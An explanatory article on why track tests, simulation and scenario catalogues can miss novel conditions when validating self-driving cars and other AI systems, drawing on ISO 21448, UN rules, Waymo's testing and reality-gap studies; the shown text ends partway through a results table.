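# Limits of closed-course testing and simulation for validating AI systems that meet novel conditions

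## What tests before release are meant to show

Before developers release an AI system that could hurt people, they test it, often outside the setting where it will work. A self-driving car drives on private tracks and in simulation long before it carries a passenger. The developer, and often a regulator, uses its behaviour there to infer how it will behave in real traffic. This inference is weakest when the car meets something the tests did not include.

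Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking a system against its written specification, for example by testing that a car stops at a stop sign as required. Validation means gathering evidence that the system is acceptable for its real use, which is harder because the specification may be incomplete. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), gives the example of a car that mishandles an uncommon road sign because nobody included that sign in the specification. The car could pass every verification test and still have this fault. The standard defines validation as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the system will meet its acceptance criteria with enough confidence. A criterion might be one accident in a given number of kilometres, and part of the evidence might be an endurance run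 of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

### Tracks and simulators

A closed course is a test track or other controlled site where testers stage situations with the real system. For example, they pull a dummy pedestrian across the lane at a set speed as a car approaches, then repeat the test after the next software update. The car's tyres, brakes and cameras are real, but the pedestrians and most of the traffic are props.

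In simulation, all or part of the system runs in a computed world. The simplest version is log replay, in which engineers feed the software sensor data that a car recorded earlier on the road and look at what the software would have done. Engineers call this an open-loop test, because the recording can't react to the software. If the new software brakes a second earlier than the recorded car did, the van behind carries on as before, and the replay no longer shows realistic traffic. A closed-loop simulator computes the consequences of each action. When the car brakes, the simulator works out whether the van brakes too and changes the car's next camera image accordingly. DGITM's *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), a methodological paper from the French transport ministry, favours closed loops where the interaction between a system and its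 surroundings matters, particularly at the limits of the conditions the system has to handle.

Simulation can include physical hardware. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a real sensor, an onboard computer or even a whole car on a test bench to a simulation, and the hardware responds to the simulated inputs.

### Scenarios and the conditions of use

Testers using either method need a scenario, a description of actors, setting and events that they can run as a test. ISO defines a scenario in terms of "scenes", which are snapshots of the surroundings and everyone in them. A scenario starts with an initial scene and moves through further scenes as events happen, such as a tree falling on the street 50 metres ahead of the vehicle. To run that scenario, someone has to specify the street, the tree, the distance and when the tree falls.

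Testing also requires a specified operational design domain, the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, times) in which the maker intends the system to operate. This domain limits what the tests must cover, and it can be narrow. *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, rules out approving a driverless vehicle for a route in Milton Keynes if it has been tested only in Greenwich and Coventry. The company considers roads too varied for "go-anywhere" approvals to be practicable in the foreseeable future.

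Specifying a car's operating domain does not ensure that the car stays within it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that older safety practice often left this to human judgement, as when a pilot decides that the weather is too bad to fly. A driverless car has to stay within its domain by itself and respond safely if a sudden event takes it outside.

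Even inside the domain, a system can meet a novel condition, meaning a situation absent from, or badly under-represented in, its training and testing. A condition can be novel to the system however common it is in the world. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, stresses this in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* because companies tend to excuse a robotaxi's mistake by calling the circumstances rare. He recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, so even an ordinary yellow raincoat was novel to it.

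A condition can also be novel without containing any unfamiliar object. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may lack this combination, which determines what the car should do.

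### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448 exists because a car can cause harm even when nothing is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed component or a software defect. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or abilities fall short. In one of its examples, a car on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The car's perception was already inaccurate, but it took a particular circumstance to set off the error. The standard calls such a circumstance a triggering condition.

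The standard sorts situations by two questions, whether the developers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a guide from a maker of simulation software, sets out the four areas that result. The braking example can illustrate them:

- Known and safe: a stationary lorry blocks the lane, engineers have tested this, and the car brakes correctly.
- Known and unsafe: engineers have found a type of sign that makes the car brake for nothing, and they can now change the software or restrict where the car drives.
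- Unknown and unsafe: a different sign, on a road that none of them has considered, has the same effect.
- Unknown and safe: the car would cope with a great many other situations that nobody has thought about, and nobody will ever notice.

*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the industry standards body ASAM, says developers aim to prove that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting further unknown, unsafe ones is low enough. Staged tests can show whether a known situation is safe, because engineers can build the scenario, run it, fix the fault and run it again. They can't do this for a road sign that nobody has considered. Before they can stage it, a person must imagine it, a recording must capture it or an algorithm must produce it, and by then it is known. Unknown situations therefore have to be discovered by other means,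 perhaps through a hazard analysis or an accident report.

Driving on public roads is a partial exception, since a test vehicle can encounter a situation that nobody described beforehand. But testers don't control when such situations arise, and other people are present when they do. ISO 21448 accordingly covers known and unknown scenarios in separate chapters, and for the unknown hazardous ones the task is to evaluate the remaining risk.

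Koopman and Widen describe the standard's method as shrinking the unknown hazardous category until no unreasonable risk is left. They add that the method assumes developers can produce a complete enough specification before deployment. Nobody can list the members of the category, so a developer who has found fifty has no direct way to tell whether fifty more remain or fifty thousand.

### "Things you have thought of"

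Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk given at a NASA workshop in October 2018, lists the strengths and weaknesses of ways to test a self-driving car. Road testing helps identify the easy cases, but it is expensive and potentially dangerous. Closed courses are safer but also expensive, and they do not scale. Simulation scales well and costs less, provided engineers balance cost against fidelity (how closely the test reproduces the real-world features that affect the system's behaviour). Koopman ends the entries on closed courses and simulation with the same limitation: "Only tests things you have thought of!"

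Closed-course testing and simulation are still useful. On a track, testers control the conditions and can repeat a manoeuvre with the real vehicle, without unplanned pedestrians in the road. A simulator can run a scenario thousands of times with small changes, at little cost per run, and can include crashes too dangerous to stage. When engineers change the software, they can test the new version in exactly the situations where the old one failed, and it is hard to think of a better way to check faults that are already known.

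Koopman's statement is a little too strong if taken literally. A log may contain an event that no engineer imagined, because a car happened to record it, and a simulator can combine ingredients in ways that nobody planned. DGITM lists the discovery of new complex scenarios among the uses of simulation, and it recommends choosing test parameters at random so that developers don't tune a system to a fixed set of known tests. But random choice only varies the parameters that someone supplied. A program that varies the speed, position and clothing colour of pedestrians will try combinations that no one wrote down, but it will never produce a horse. It is more accurate to say that both methods test only situations built from what a person or dataset has supplied. How much this leaves out depends on how rare situations are distributed. Koopman suspected a heavy tail, with so many kinds of rare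 event that together they account for a large share of the risk.

### The UN's combined method

Regulators have responded by relying on more than one kind of test. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that sets common vehicle rules, has developed the New Assessment/Test Method for automated driving. *IWG on VMAD* (Onoda, 2021), a presentation by a co-chair of the working group responsible, summarises the method as a catalogue of scenarios and five "pillars". The forum adopted the method's master document in June 2021, according to the record of UNECE's *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)* (2021).

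Simulation, the first pillar, takes the system through a wide range of situations from the catalogue, including those too dangerous or awkward to stage. Track tests put the real vehicle through a smaller selection under controlled conditions, and road tests put it into ordinary traffic. Auditors then examine the maker's documents and safety management, and check whether the tests together cover the scenarios well enough. The last pillar, in-service monitoring, begins after release and adds newly observed situations to the catalogue.

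DGITM's reason for combining the pillars is that no single one can reliably establish a system's safety. The pillars also depend on one another. A simulator's results are only as good as its models, so engineers have to run some of the same scenarios physically and compare the results. They can repeat only a fraction of the scenarios this way, because a simulator can run far more than a track can, so that fraction has to be representative of the rest.

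The catalogue is the delicate part. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, call the number of scenarios that a car may encounter in its lifetime "virtually infinite". The two researchers, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, note that the UN group left it to others to supply the tools for applying its method, and they look to linked databases across Europe to widen coverage. They also show how a catalogue can yield an estimate of risk. For each scenario, engineers multiply three quantities and then add up the results:

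risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity of the crash)

Exposure here is how often the car will meet the scenario, which engineers can estimate from data that vehicles upload as they drive. They get the probability and severity from simulation. The sum should cover every scenario in the operational design domain, but in practice it can cover only those that someone has collected, so it leaves out the risk from the rest, however large.

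Agreement between the track and the simulator is also weaker evidence than it looks, because testers draw the scenarios for both from one catalogue, and any situation missing from it goes untested in both. Of the five pillars, only road testing and in-service monitoring expose the car to situations that nobody listed. A UN regulation that Op den Camp and de Gelder cite reflects some limit of this kind. It requires that an automated system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which leaves open what happens in the unforeseeable ones.

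On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which give this approach legal form. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a news agency's version of the UN announcement, manufacturers' main duties are to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, show that their virtual tools meet credibility criteria, and keep monitoring and reporting after deployment. In the announcement, the rules were expected to come into force in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

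### Why the evidence comes mostly from cars

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from cars, for practical reasons. Cars fail in public, and city agencies count the failures. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents, reported by San Francisco's fire department, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. Standards committees have spent years agreeing on definitions of "scenario" and "triggering condition", and human drivers provide an accident rate for comparison.

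Armies publish less, but they face the same difficulty, and some of the same engineers have worked on it. Koopman's 2018 slides include a military demonstrator vehicle with a target weight of 8.5 tonnes and a target speed of 80 kilometres an hour. A proving ground for such a vehicle is also a closed course. If the exercise includes an enemy, the planners have to script the enemy's moves, and a real opponent has every reason to act differently.

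Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also assemble test cases before release, though they have no test track. They write some prompts by hand, collect others, run the model on them and score the answers. Each additional run costs very little and endangers nobody. However, users can type anything, so the model has hardly any operational design domain. If the test set omits a kind of request that the model handles badly, the failure will first appear in a user's conversation.

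## How testers turn the world into a list of scenarios, and what drops out

People choose what goes into a chatbot's test set or a car's scenario catalogue. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published one of the most detailed accounts of such choices. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the catalogue that Waymo's engineers built before they took the human drivers out of its cars in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The catalogue covers situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve at once. Waymo uses separate methods to examine sensor failures and other faults.

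### Where the scenarios come from

The engineers first listed road users, starting and finishing positions, manoeuvres, traffic signals and road features, then combined them systematically. They removed combinations that cannot produce a conflict, such as two cars approaching from opposite directions and both turning right. They also removed those outside the operational design domain, so a car that never makes unprotected left turns does not need to be tested on them. Then they listed conditions that could make a scene harder, such as a low sun, a steep hill or a hidden object.

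*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) suggests that traffic law and the standards road builders follow can supply terms for such a vocabulary. It also describes expert hazard analysis, in which specialists go through the situations a car may operate in and ask where wrong behaviour would be dangerous. They rate each danger by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be and how well the people involved could control it.

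Waymo's engineers next compared their list with records of human crashes, since people will presumably go on making the same mistakes around driverless cars. Police reports lack detail about how the vehicles moved before impact, and some types of collision often go unreported, so the engineers added studies that had recorded ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors, dashcam footage, and logs from Waymo's own fleet. Fleet logs are plentiful but mostly uneventful. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data her fleet collects is helpful, according to the technology publication Tech Brew.

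For San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, the engineers kept the core scenarios from an earlier service in Phoenix's suburbs and looked for how the new areas differed. The new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians. In San Francisco, the cars were 50 times as likely to meet more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. Actual conflicts are too rare in driving data to count, so the engineers searched for conditions that can lead to them, such as dense crowds and double-parked vehicles. They added scenarios in which a person breaks out of a group into the road, a scooter rider swerves off a crossing, and someone jumps from the back of a delivery lorry.

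### From a sentence to a run

Menzel and colleagues named the steps between a description and a test, and ISO and UN documents have since adopted the names. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car following a lorry around a curve in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and gives each a range. The curve becomes a radius, the lanes get a width, and each vehicle gets a position, with the lorry required to be further along the road because the car "follows" it. A concrete scenario picks one value for every quantity, and it is the only kind that a simulator or a track crew can run.

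Testers lose information at both steps. They first have to choose which quantities matter when describing a "lorry", and Menzel and colleagues say they left out its dimensions, weight and engine power to keep their example short. Testers then have to choose which points within each range to run.

A concrete scenario becomes a test case once someone adds the expected behaviour, including acceptable variations. Waymo bases the expected behaviour on a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Engineers run the model and the car through the same simulated scenarios and compare the numbers of collisions and likely serious injuries. They group the scenarios into 35 types of conflict, and the car has to do at least as well as the model in each group as a whole. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require this in every scenario. The model simulates braking, swerving left and swerving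 right, and keeps the best result, whereas a human driver has to choose one.

This criterion affects which scenarios are worth including. If the model avoids a crash easily, the scenario is little help in comparing the car with the model, so Waymo's engineers have no reason to collect many like it. But a car can fail where an attentive person would have no trouble, as the perception system in Koopman's account did with people in yellow clothing. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such failures to Waymo's other methods, including hazard analysis and replaying large amounts of recorded driving.

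### Thousands of simulations, seventy track tests

The catalogue for San Francisco and Phoenix held more than 13,000 scenarios, and Waymo ran all of them in simulation. Much of the sensor data came from a closed course, where drivers staged and recorded manoeuvres with safe margins. Engineers could then change the other vehicles' speeds or positions in the recordings to make the conflicts more urgent. For each new service, the company also repeated about 70 scenarios physically, with the same software, to check the simulator.

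Those 70 could involve only soft targets, such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists, because the car had to be able to hit them without hurting anyone. Staging a scenario also takes people and time. Before a recording session on the track, the crew rehearses with one vehicle or person moving at a time, marks the last point at which the car can brake, and practises getting out of the way. A track can therefore test a few speeds in a range, while a simulator can step through the whole range.

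In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) count a staged event on a track as a kind of simulation, because it happens only when testers make it happen.

### The parameter nobody listed

A worked example shows how large the numbers get. Take one logical scenario, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and give it ten parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and height, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, the van's length and its gap from the kerb, the width of the lane, the slope of the road, its slipperiness and the height of the sun. If testers try five values of each, in every combination, they need

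5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5^10 = 9,765,625 runs.

If a simulated run takes ten seconds, a thousand computers would finish all the runs in a little over a day. A track crew working day and night would need about 186 years at ten minutes per run.

Suppose the colour of the pedestrian's coat also affects whether the car detects the person, but nobody listed it. The simulator still has to draw the coat in some colour, so the pedestrian wears the default, perhaps grey, in all 9.8 million runs. The car could pass every run and still fail to detect a pedestrian in a yellow coat. Trying ten speeds instead of five would only add runs with the same grey coat. Testing five coat colours would raise the total to about 48.8 million runs, which a large company could afford, but someone has to suspect that colour matters before adding it to the list.

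In *TSC2CARLA*, Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center trace this problem to the form of the logical scenario, which leaves out of the test whatever its author does not specify. They propose a more abstract form, in which the author states only what must hold (for example, that a parked vehicle hides a cyclist at some moment) and leaves everything else free. Software then picks varied concrete cases that satisfy the description. This removes some accidental restrictions, but the method still relies on someone to write a "world model" that defines the types of road user and road.

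Real catalogues contain many scenario types, and testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, cite one calculation of 10^31 possible test cases for an example set of scenarios, which a reduction method cut to 120 million. Another calculation gave 1.8 × 10^37 for a system that assists with overtaking. They advise caution about both figures because they depend on how many parameters and values the researchers chose. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, instead estimated how many scenarios would match the test distance required for a purely statistical proof of safety. The number was about ten times what they thought developers could feasibly simulate.

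Engineers therefore treat many cases as equivalent and test one of them. For example, when a car pulls out of a driveway, Waymo's engineers assume that the number of lanes in the same direction, from two to five, makes little difference because the conflict takes place in the nearest one. This is a sensible guess about how the software behaves, but a system that learned from data may react to differences its engineers would ignore. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every possible appearance of objects could make the catalogue hundreds to thousands of times larger, and they rely on separate tests of the perception system instead.

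*Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues showing that testing evenly spaced values within a range can miss scenarios more dangerous than any it includes. Search algorithms that concentrate on the dangerous regions can help, but they search only the parameters testers give them.

### Four kinds of omission

The simplest omission is an object or event that nobody included. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), from a blog on self-driving safety, describes a test car that met kangaroos in Australia. Its software assumed that an animal's feet were on the ground when estimating the animal's distance, so hopping made the estimate wrong. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have revealed the fault. To help developers avoid such gaps, Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational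 Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, compiled a list of things to consider when validating a driverless vehicle. It includes funeral processions, street dining, draft animals, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft, but they say that no such list is likely to be complete.

A catalogue can also include the right object but give it too narrow a range of behaviour. Scooter riders and skateboarders look much like people on foot, but they move faster and change direction suddenly. In San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, they passed within three metres of Waymo's cars at more than five metres per second 17 times as often as in the suburbs. If testers had based their range of pedestrian speeds on people walking, none of the pedestrians in their tests would have moved like these riders.

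Ordinary things can also appear in untested combinations, as with Koopman's fixed and hand-held stop signs. The clues that distinguish the two are unreliable. A worker holding the sign is probably wearing a high-visibility vest, but the roadworks may be around a corner, and a detailed map may be out of date or unavailable. At a school, cars must wait when a crossing guard holds out a stop paddle, but not when it is just hanging at the guard's side.

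Finally, testers may include the right scenario but specify the wrong behaviour for it. Suppose the catalogue does include a person holding a stop sign, but the engineer copied the pass criterion from the fixed sign, which requires the car to stop, let the person cross and then proceed. A car that drives into the roadworks would then pass, and a car that correctly waits would fail for getting stuck. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool. Engineers without expertise in autonomy might require both that the arm "shall not contact objects" and that it "shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other.

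Waymo faced a milder doubt about what counts as good behaviour when a new software release braked earlier and harder for a crossing pedestrian. The old release had braked lightly and passed close by. Simulated collisions in that group of scenarios rose, although the engineers considered the new behaviour more cautious. The release still met the criterion, so they made no further changes. They may well have been right, but the old version would have looked better on collision count alone.

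### Three causes of failure in service

A failure in service can have one of three causes: nobody foresaw the condition, someone foresaw it but nobody tested it, or the developer tested it and the system passed when it should not have.

The kangaroo was an *unforeseen* condition, at least for the team that built the car. Collecting such cases one at a time has limits. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that there are so many odd situations that a car is always meeting new ones, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball.

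Some conditions are *foreseen but untested* because time and money are limited, or because testers decided that two cases were equivalent. Waymo's data suggest that such conditions are common, though they are hard to separate from unforeseen ones. Before its San Francisco and Phoenix launch, the company reviewed 419 road-testing events in which a test driver had taken over. In each, a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided with a road user who had done something surprising. The catalogue did not cover 106 of these events, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way that was not in the catalogue. A car pulling out of a driveway is easy to foresee, but the engineers had not foreseen all the ways it could happen. To classify such a failure, it helps to check whether the developer's records described the condition closely enough for someone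 to have written the test.

A *misleading pass* can come from a wrong expectation, as with the copied stop-sign criterion, or from a test that differs from reality in some way that matters. The system may also give the right answer for a bad reason. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical vehicle that stops whenever it sees a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. It would pass every test with a normal stop sign. Repeated testing can make this worse. Koopman, Kane and Black describe the "pesticide paradox", named after insects that survive a familiar poison. Once engineers have fixed a system until it passes a set of tests, the remaining faults are the ones those tests cannot find.

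Tech Brew notes that Waymo's cars have had trouble around school buses, which are common and easy to foresee, so a more imaginative list of strange objects would not have helped. Waymo may have tested too few school-bus situations, or it may have tested them and got misleading passes. An outsider cannot tell which, but the company needs to know, because more tests of the same kind would fix only the first problem.

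### What a coverage figure measures

Developers often summarise a scenario catalogue with a coverage figure, a percentage meant to show how much of the relevant world it includes. *SCOUT* (2025), a proposal for checking coverage automatically, defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Nobody can calculate coverage in this sense, because there is no complete list of possible hazards to divide by.

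De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose figures that developers can calculate. They want a percentage that can reach 100% in practice, which rules out counting concrete scenarios, since their number is virtually infinite. Instead, they count categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and tags, which are details such as "lorry" or "slower vehicle". With *n* as the number of examples wanted for each pairing of tag and category, the formula is

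coverage = sum over all pairings of min(*n*, examples found) ÷ (*n* × number of tags × number of categories).

Using the minimum means that a thousand examples of one pairing can't make up for the absence of another. The researchers tried this on drone recordings from six places on German motorways, with more than 40,000 kilometres of driving. Using ten categories and 18 tags, they extracted over 200,000 scenarios. With *n* set to 10, coverage was 100%. However, the only road users among the tags were cars and lorries, so the absence of pedestrians or motorcycles could not have lowered the score.

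A second measure is the share of recorded time that falls within at least one scenario, which came to about 75%. For the rest of the time, no vehicle near the car fitted any of the ten descriptions. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding one more category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the car under study), would raise the figure to 100%. That increase would require no new driving data. They also warn that two categories as broad as "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would be enough to reach 100%.

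These figures help a team find scenarios with few examples. The motorway data contained 102,308 examples of following a steadily moving vehicle and only 819 of merging into an occupied lane, so the team would know what to collect next. But the denominator is always a list that people wrote. A description of the operational design domain has the same limit because, as Ryan and McDermid (2024) observe in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, it also comes from what people understand about how conditions vary. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish the designed domain from the conditions a vehicle actually meets, and leave it to future research to measure how far the first covers the second.

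Waymo's review of 419 road events is better evidence about the world because the events came from outside the catalogue, though it includes only moments when a test driver intervened and only events that occurred on those streets during testing. *Coverage Driven Metrics* recommends tracking how often such surprises appear. A long stretch without any shows that further driving has become an inefficient way to find them, but many may remain, and estimating how many is a separate statistical problem.

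### When an opponent chooses the conditions

The Department of Defense guidebook lists weather, terrain, background traffic, friendly forces and enemy actions among the conditions testers have to vary, and estimates "billions to trillions" of possible combinations. It also says that fast simulation can examine trillions of scenarios, so the number alone may be manageable. Enemy actions are a harder problem because testers have to guess them, and a military opponent, unlike a pedestrian near a self-driving car, may study the test plan to find out what it omits.

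The guidebook describes several ways an opponent can create conditions that favourable tests would miss. An enemy can jam the data links a vehicle relies on or feed false information through them. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a machine-learning component produce the wrong output. A human operator might notice that something looked wrong, but an autonomous system often works with little or no oversight. Realistic training and test data are also scarce, especially for combat against a foreign adversary.

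This undermines the usual way of setting priorities. In civil traffic, engineers can give less weight to a condition that cars almost never meet, because its rarity keeps its contribution to the risk small. But once an opponent discovers that a pattern on a roof confuses a drone, that pattern may appear on every roof, so its frequency in past data no longer indicates how often the drone will meet it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls it "a certainty" that deployed AI models will meet conditions absent from their training data. It warns of a system that mislabels an object and so misinforms a decision about what to attack.

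A military's own needs also change. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could work out new techniques themselves, but an autonomous surveillance aircraft built to use satellite navigation may have to fly in a war where the enemy blocks the signal, and testers would have to establish whether it can. The guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which testers play the opponent and try to make the system fail. They can add each successful trick to the catalogue, but a real enemy can keep inventing new ones after testing ends.

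## Where simulated and track results differ from real operation

Even when the catalogue includes a dangerous situation, a test of it can give the wrong result, because testers run an imitation of the event and the system may respond differently to the real one. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real results the reality gap. It gives developers false confidence when a system passes the test but fails on the road. It can also cause a false alarm, where a system fails the test but would have coped on the road, and engineers may spend weeks on a fault that exists only in the simulator.

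*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap. It points out that an inaccuracy affects a test result only if it changes the car's behavior enough to turn a pass into a fail or the reverse. For example, more realistic images may not change how the car drives, but a slight delay may determine whether it stops in time. Engineers therefore have to judge the fidelity of each part separately, and for a particular use.

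### The parts of a simulator

The fastest simulators have no sensor model. They give the driving software the exact position of every object, so it can't overlook a pedestrian. More detailed ones render camera images and calculate where the pulses of a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, would land. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) say that lighting, materials and reflections remain hard to reproduce. Real sensors often fail because of such details. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality* notes that a tree's shadow can confuse a self-driving car and that a radar echo from a manhole cover can look like a lorry. Tests in a simulator without these effects won't reveal the failures they cause. Simulation can also cause failures that wouldn't happen on a real road, because a neural network trained on real photographs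 may misread a rendered street that any person would find clear.

A simulator's vehicle model calculates how the car moves when the software steers, accelerates or brakes. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent identical steering commands to a small model car and its simulated copy. The simulated car's turning radius averaged about 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The mismatch was larger on left turns, probably because the copy's settings came from right turns. A simulated test of this car could miss a collision caused by running wide on a left-hand bend.

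Vehicle models can be very inaccurate near the limit of a tyre's grip. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, studied the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Their simulator gave sideways accelerations of up to about 4.9 g, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. It also showed only about a tenth of the body roll they measured on a real Mini Cooper, although harder cornering should increase roll. They suspect the simulated suspension is too stiff.

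A simulation also has to model other road users, and it is hard to say what a correct model would be because people behave differently. If simulated drivers always brake for the car being tested, the simulation misses the crashes it would have with drivers who don't. Simulated pedestrians who walk a fixed line regardless of traffic produce collisions that a real person would have avoided by stepping back.

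Finally, the computer that runs the driving software affects how long the car takes to react. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels another 1.4 metres with each extra tenth of a second. Developers may also compress their neural networks to fit the computer in the vehicle, and then have to repeat simulated tests because the compressed version can behave differently.

### Why a recording can't show how others would react

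Developers can replay recorded traffic instead of modelling how other people behave, but the recorded road users can't react, so a replay can produce a crash that wouldn't happen on the road. If the recorded car slowed down on a motorway and a lorry merged in front of it, the lorry still merges in the replay when new software keeps the car at its original speed. On the road, the lorry driver might have seen the gap closing and waited.

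Replay can also make a car look safer than it is. In a recording, a cyclist might swerve around a car that is creeping forward. If new software moves the car further out, the replayed cyclist still swerves by the same amount, whereas a real cyclist might have had no room left.

The recorded sensor data have a similar limit. Once the new software would have steered the car half a metre to the left, all later images are from the wrong position. In a purely open-loop test, the software's steering errors never accumulate, because every image was recorded from the original driver's path. Software that steers slightly towards the kerb in every frame could score well and still leave the road when it controls the car.

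*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined two earlier open-loop measures, including the average distance between the software's planned path and the recorded one. Neither correlated much with results from a closed-loop simulator, where errors accumulate as they do not in open-loop tests.

Engineers can make a recording interactive by replacing the recorded people with models, or by training a world model to generate what happens next. The result then depends on how well those models predict events that aren't in the recording. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a learned simulator may match its recordings closely and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. Waymo's review of 419 road events has the same problem, since nobody could observe what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over.

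### The same cases in simulation and on a track

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulated and physical results is to run the same cases in both settings. In an early example, Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a simulated copy of part of GoMentum Station, a large test site in California (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). They tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates, and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

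About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team tested seven of the cases on the track in 23 runs, using a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform. Two of the seven had been unsafe in simulation, three marginal and two comfortably safe. In the eight runs of the unsafe cases, the car behaved unsafely five times (62.5%) and hit the dummy once. In the 15 runs of the other cases, it behaved safely 14 times (93.3%).

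Simulation was useful for choosing track tests, since it led the team to a real collision within a few runs. The results are weaker evidence that a car that passes in simulation is safe. In the one case that was safe in simulation but went wrong on the track, the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in one of the two "comfortably safe" cases. On the track, the distance fell to 1.94 metres in one run but was 5.73 and 6.36 metres in the others. In another case, the distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs, so a single track test would have been weak evidence there too.

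Some of this variation came from the track itself. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors could also shift the car's starting position. Other differences came from the simulator. Its lidar returned fewer points, and its car turned more sharply, possibly because it handled a slight uphill slope badly. Even identical simulations produced different paths. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

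Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data to look for the causes of the six unsafe runs. They attributed the collision to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four other runs, Apollo had apparently alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and driving on.

The 2025 model-car experiment separated sensor errors from vehicle errors more clearly. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco ran the same indoor courses in four ways: fully simulated, fully real, with the real car driving on simulated sensor data, and with simulated objects added to the car's real sensor data, which is called mixed reality. They tested a neural network that steered directly from camera images and a system that detected obstacles by lidar and used separate software to plan a path. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left the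 road.

| Driving system and course | All real | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
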